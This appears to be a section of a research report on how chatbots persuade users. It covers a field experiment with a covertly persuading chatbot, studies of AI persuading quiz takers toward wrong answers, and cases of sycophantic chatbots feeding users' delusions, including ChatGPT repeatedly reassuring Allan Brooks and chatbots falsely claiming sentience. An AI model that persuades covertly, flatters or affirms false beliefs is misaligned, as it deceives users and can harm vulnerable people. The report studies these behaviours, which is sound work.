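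Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal gives it no natural occasion to discuss the minimum wage, so an assistant's audience is not the same as an audience for political argument. How much a biased assistant could persuade people depends on how often political topics come up and how well it uses those opportunities.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Joshua Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment that appeared on 26 November 2026. Kalla also co-wrote the review of 49 campaign experiments described at the start of this report. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three arrangements:

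- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

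A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. If opinions on the policy form a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move a person from the middle to beyond 64 percent of the population. A shift of 0.034 would move the same person beyond 51 percent.

No rival speaker took part in either kind of persuasion. If the absence of a rival were enough to make private chats persuasive, eight weeks of them should have changed people's views more than one sitting did. The subject doesn't explain why they didn't, because the open conversation showed that people could change their minds about this policy. Anything participants heard about the policy elsewhere should have reached all three groups about equally.

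The simplest explanation for the gap is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. The group average includes any participants who never raised the subject. If only one participant in ten discussed the policy, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who did, about as large as the shift from the open conversation. If everybody discussed it weekly, the same average would mean that covert argument hardly works. The difference matters for a user who asks an assistant about politics, but not for the overall influence of an assistant that waits to be asked.

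Hiding a chatbot's purpose probably also makes it less persuasive. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling the chatbot to conceal its purpose cut the share of people who chose a sponsored e-book from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. Measured against the search engine's 22.4 percent, a reasonable baseline, concealment removed about half of the chatbot's advantage. In Kalla's experiment, the covert effect was about nine-tenths smaller than the open one. Everyone in the shopping experiment had come to pick a book, so the chatbot always had an opportunity to recommend one. The two experiments covered very different subjects, but together they suggest that secrecy explains part of the gap in Kalla's experiment and lack of opportunity explains much of the rest.

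Timing may also have contributed. The open conversation came at the end, when its arguments would still have been fresh, while the effect of anything the covert chatbot said in the second week had a month and a half to fade. Holding the open conversation in the first week would have made for a fairer comparison of lasting influence, though its effect would probably still have been much larger after the usual fading.

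Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems correct for a persuader who has to wait for the right moment, but it applies less to people who go to a chatbot wanting an argument or advice on how to vote. They already give the chatbot the attention that others withhold, so the effect on them may be closer to 21 points than to 1.

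The experiment also covered only one economic policy and one custom-built chatbot. A controversy that comes up every day would give a covert persuader more openings, and users might have fewer objections on an unfamiliar subject. An operator could tell a chatbot to steer the conversation towards politics, but users might notice. People may also rely more on an assistant they have used for years.

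A shift of one percentage point is not always negligible. If an assistant with 100 million users argued for one side of a policy question on which they were evenly divided, a one-point shift among the 50 million opponents would be 500,000 people. Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for a canvasser's visit or phone call near a general election was 0.58 points, and no campaign can visit 50 million people. A policy question and a choice between candidates are not really comparable, but the example shows that the difficulty of reaching people protects the public much less from a company that already has an audience than from a campaign that has a good chatbot but no audience.

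### Whether repetition adds up

People may use an assistant for much longer than eight weeks, and small influences might accumulate. Chen and colleagues thought chatbots would very likely become more persuasive over time, as users came to trust them and feel attached to them.

Fading limits how far accumulation can go. Suppose each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* of any earlier shift survives until the next one. After *n* conversations, the total shift is

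*d* × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

In the 2025 British experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 81 percent remains from one week to the next, and eight weekly conversations would produce 4.3 times the effect of one. If Kalla's covert chatbot had exactly one opportunity a week to persuade, its effect of 0.034 standard deviations would imply about 0.008 per opportunity. Continuing weekly conversations for years would produce only about 5.3 times the effect of one, because the weekly loss would eventually cancel the weekly gain. That limit would be higher if, as the later follow-ups suggest, part of every shift fades very slowly.

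The formula also assumes that the eighth conversation works as well as the first. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that this assumption did not hold for an AI, at least in a quiz. In their main experiment, 1,242 people served as quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-answer questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Most quiz takers chatted during the quiz with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they argued for.

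Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when it argued for a wrong answer and 3.5 points when it argued for the right one. But its influence weakened as the interactions went on, while the humans' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

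People have ample opportunity to discover that an adviser is unreliable when it is wrong half the time and some of its errors are easy to spot. This may be harder with a political chatbot, because users can rarely check whether a tariff will have the effects it predicted, and its accuracy on recipes and spreadsheets may earn trust that carries over to tariffs. The quiz also asked all its questions in one session. Still, it shows that repeated contact need not build trust, and that a persuader who often misleads people may lose credibility.

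An experiment that randomly varied how many persuasive conversations people have over several months could settle the matter, but it would have to be enormous. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated experiments with partisan articles and video clips, in which the effect of a single short item could last up to a week. Detecting whether the effects of several items add up, however, would have required an unrealistic number of respondents. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Chatbots that argue openly have larger effects than a news clip, so it should be easier to test whether their effects add up than to do the same for covert chatbots.

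### When one agreeable chatbot becomes the main adviser

A small number of people have changed their beliefs far more than the averages in this report suggest. After weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot, they developed delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. The user supplied an idea, and the chatbot agreed with it and built on it, usually without having been told to persuade the user of anything.

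The best documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, whom Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman wrote about in The New York Times in August 2025. Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks that May, he spent some 300 hours talking to it, and it praised his ideas until he believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to experts and government agencies to warn them. He also doubted himself and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time.

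Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance it was real was close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it answered that the discovery was not real after all.

Brooks's own doubts had not been enough, because he kept taking them to ChatGPT. Gemini judged the story without having taken part in the earlier conversation, and that seems to have mattered more than which company had made it. When the two reporters gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude and let them continue it, both responded much as ChatGPT had. A second chatbot can therefore act as a rival to the first, provided the user does not give it the long exchange that led the first one into error. Brooks was already suspicious enough to ask a second chatbot, but many people in his position may not be.

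Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined Brooks's transcript in October 2025 with automated tools for detecting unhealthy chatbot behaviour. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85 percent showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was special.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. These statements may have prolonged the conversations, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted them. Because all 19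 people reported harm, the study can describe these spirals but cannot show how often long conversations lead to them.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which agreement alone can produce a delusional spiral even in an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates every belief exactly as the rules of probability require. In the model, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot sometimes picks the reply that most supports it, and the user becomes surer and voices it again.

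The chatbot does not have to lie. Suppose that six true findings bear on an idea the user thinks as likely true as false. Three of them each double the odds that it is true, and three each halve the odds. Somebody who hears all six is back where they started. An agreeable chatbot mentions only the three favourable ones, and a user who takes them for a fair sample arrives at

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

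or 89 percent confidence. Chandra and colleagues found that limiting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not prevent them, and that neither did warning users that it might be flattering them. A wary user will discount the chatbot's agreement but cannot ignore it entirely, since an honest chatbot would also agree if the idea were right. The model shows that spirals are possible without any flaw in the user's reasoning. How common they are among real people is a separate matter, because real users also talk to friends, sleep and lose interest.

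Chatbots differ greatly in how readily they give in to repeated false claims. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven models in which the same false statement came up repeatedly within a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of the responses affirmed it, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The test used plain falsehoods, such as a square having five sides, which are easier to recognise as false than a grand theory that grows a little with each message.

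Two estimates from AI companies suggest that serious cases are rare. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 people out of roughly 800 million, but many of them would have been ill without a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and judged that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This measures the risk in a conversation, and most of those users may have come to no harm.

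Severe cases this rare can coexist with tiny average effects. If 7 users in 10,000 moved by 80 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else moved, the average would rise by less than 0.06 points, too little for any experiment described here to detect. If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, each would have contained fewer than one such person on average. The field experiment is therefore good evidence of how a covertly biased assistant affects public opinion on one policy over two months, but it provides almost no evidence of how an agreeable assistant affects the few people who talk to it for fourteen hours a day.
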